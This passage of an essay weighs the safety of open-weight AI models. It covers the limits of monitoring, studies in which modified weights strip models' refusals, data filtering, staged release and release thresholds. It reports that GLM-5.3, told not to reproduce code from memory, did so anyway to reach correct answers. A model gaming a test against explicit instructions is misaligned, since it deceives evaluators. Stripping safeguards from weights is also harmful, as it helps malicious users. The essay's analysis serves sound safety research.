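The lag also weakens the penalty in the deterrence inequality. Often the worst a provider can do is ban a customer, and a customer with a nearly equal model on his own machine loses only the difference between the two models. He also has little financial reason to stay, since AISI estimates that one run of its long attacks costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

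Even so, some attackers use monitored models. The espionage group GTG-1002 chose Claude in 2025 although it could have downloaded a model. It may have wanted the best model available, or not have expected anyone to notice. Monitoring will probably keep catching attackers like this, and it covers the newest abilities while few models have them. But many harmful uses don't need the newest abilities. An open model from last year can rank forty patients or sort a list of protesters, so the time to prepare for these uses has already run out.

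### Safeguards inside the weights

If nobody can monitor a downloaded model, any limits on its use have to be built into the model and stay in place. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses an average of 96.6% of harmful requests on three tests, more than any other open-weight model. But this figure applies to the model as Mistral published it, and people who have the weights can change them.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how well refusals survive such changes. They tried nine kinds of modification on 21 open-weight models and looked for versions that answered harmful requests while losing no more than 10% of their score on a test of general ability. They rated the answers from 0 for no help to 1 for full and convincing help. At least one modification pushed the rating above 0.74 for every model, including five versions of a Llama model that researchers had hardened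 against tampering.

The 21 models were small, with up to 8 billion parameters, and the ratings are for the most successful of many attempts. A casual user might try once and give up, but one skilled person can share an altered copy with everyone else, so the worst case is what matters for a public release.

Claims by the inventors of such defences also need outside checks. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that researchers often report that these defences resist thousands of steps of hostile retraining, while independent testers found that the best defences withstood only several hundred. Harmless retraining can also weaken refusals. A hospital that retrains M on the names of its clinics could unintentionally remove some of M's safeguards.

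Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model in the first place works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch after removing biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. They used a list of keywords to find suspicious documents, and in some versions a small classifier to put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tasks, and they withstood more than ten times as much hostile retraining as earlier defences.

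However, O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use the missing information when it was put in the prompt. None of the defences they tried withstood an attack that combined such prompts with retraining. Their models had only 6.9 billion parameters, and they tested harmless knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, so the results may not carry over to a model like GLM-5.3.

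Filtering is best suited to knowledge that few honest users need. It is less suited to the skill of finding flaws in software, because the people who repair software need that skill too. Ranking patients takes little more than the ability to read, and no filter could remove that ability without ruining the model.

A deployer also cannot rely on telling a model what not to do. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests in which the security company Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to repeat code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to reach correct answers. Even a refusal that survived every modification would not suit all buyers, since a US court has upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic partly because of restrictions trained into Claude.

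### The case for open weights

A patient may be glad that the hospital runs the model on site, because her referral letter doesn't have to leave the building.

The hospital no longer has to trust the provider either. Nobody outside the hospital can swap, update or withdraw the model, and a regulator can reproduce the hospital's answers without the developer's help. This makes it much easier to prove which model produced a given answer, although open weights also make it much harder to find out what other answers exist.

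Independent research also depends on open models. Hossain's and O'Brien's tests both required access to weights, and AISI's researchers use open models for some of their safety work. But Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires.

The political argument for downloadable models is that a few companies shouldn't control a technology that everyone needs. Mozilla's examples include a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and East African farmers whose phones can diagnose diseased cassava leaves without a signal. None of them needed a provider's permission. In June 2026, the United States temporarily restricted the distribution of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров*. A French hospital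 whose booking system relied on one of those models would have had good reason to worry about losing access.

This argument is also relevant to the fear that a small group could use AI to seize power. Such a group would be more dangerous if nobody else had capable models, but open weights would also give the group a model that no provider could stop it from using. So it isn't obvious that openness makes a coup less likely.

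Some supporters of open weights have a commercial interest in them, though that doesn't make their arguments wrong. Mint's *Nvidia launches Nemotron 4 as Jensen Huang returns as CEO* reports that Huang, the head of Nvidia, backed an open letter against restrictions in July. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models. Mozilla says Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

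### Withholding and staged release

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a disagreement over open-weight models that are good at hacking. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, and its head, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated and that the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities", because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't.

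Papadatos's point is strongest where defence is slow, because a release can't be undone if defenders turn out to need another year. Delangue's example shows that defenders benefit from having a capable model, but a developer could give them one without publishing it. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their models' strongest hacking abilities only to organizations that register. But this lets the companies decide who counts as a defender, and they may leave out a small hospital abroad.

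Staged release is a compromise in which the developer first offers the model on its own servers or to selected testers, and publishes the weights later. During the first stage, the developer still has accounts and records, and can withdraw the model if something goes wrong. In August 2026, Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai had security partners test the model in the meantime.

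Two weeks is a short time for testing. The press reported Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 at the beginning of October and Irregular's at the end of the month, when the weights had been public for weeks. If testers have a 10% chance each week of finding a serious danger, they have a 19% chance of finding it within two weeks and about a 94% chance within six months (1 − 0.9²⁶). A delay also does little unless the developer is willing to cancel the release if the tests go badly.

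### Would the argument condemn every open release?

Under the strong form of the argument, deploying a capable model is unsafe if nobody can verify its use. "Capable" here has to mean something like "able to help a malicious user do grave harm that he couldn't easily do otherwise", because the argument is only about models that people could use to do such harm. It therefore doesn't rule out openly releasing a model that recognises diseased cassava leaves, however many unknown copies there are.

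Under a threshold like this, all but a few open releases would be acceptable. Most of the work would also move from verification to evaluation, because it is too late to control use once the weights are public. The developer has to find out before release what the worst user could do. Because users can remove refusals, testers would have to measure a modified model's abilities and give little weight to how often the original refuses.

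Such measurements may miss an ability that somebody discovers later, or overestimate one. When Irregular planted flaws in open-source code, GLM-5.3 drew on remembered code in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, so the model may be worse at finding flaws in unfamiliar programs.

It also matters whether the threshold for withholding a model rises as more capable models become public. If GLM-5.3 is already public, a second model with the same abilities adds little danger. But a developer could make the same argument for each slightly better model, and after ten small steps the public would have a model that nobody would have released in one. A fixed threshold, such as whether a model gives substantial help to a beginner who wants to make a biological weapon, avoids this.

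A threshold that only some developers respect may only delay the release of a dangerous model. If each of five developers independently has a 20% chance of releasing one, the chance that at least one does is about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). The White House's voluntary framework for cyber-risk reviews covers certain closed models, but according to The Next Web, it doesn't cover open ones so far.

Models that can rank patients have been public for years, so no plausible threshold would keep the hospital from using one to do so. A health regulator who wanted to stop this would have to look for the computer running the model and ask the clerk who uses it what she uses it for.
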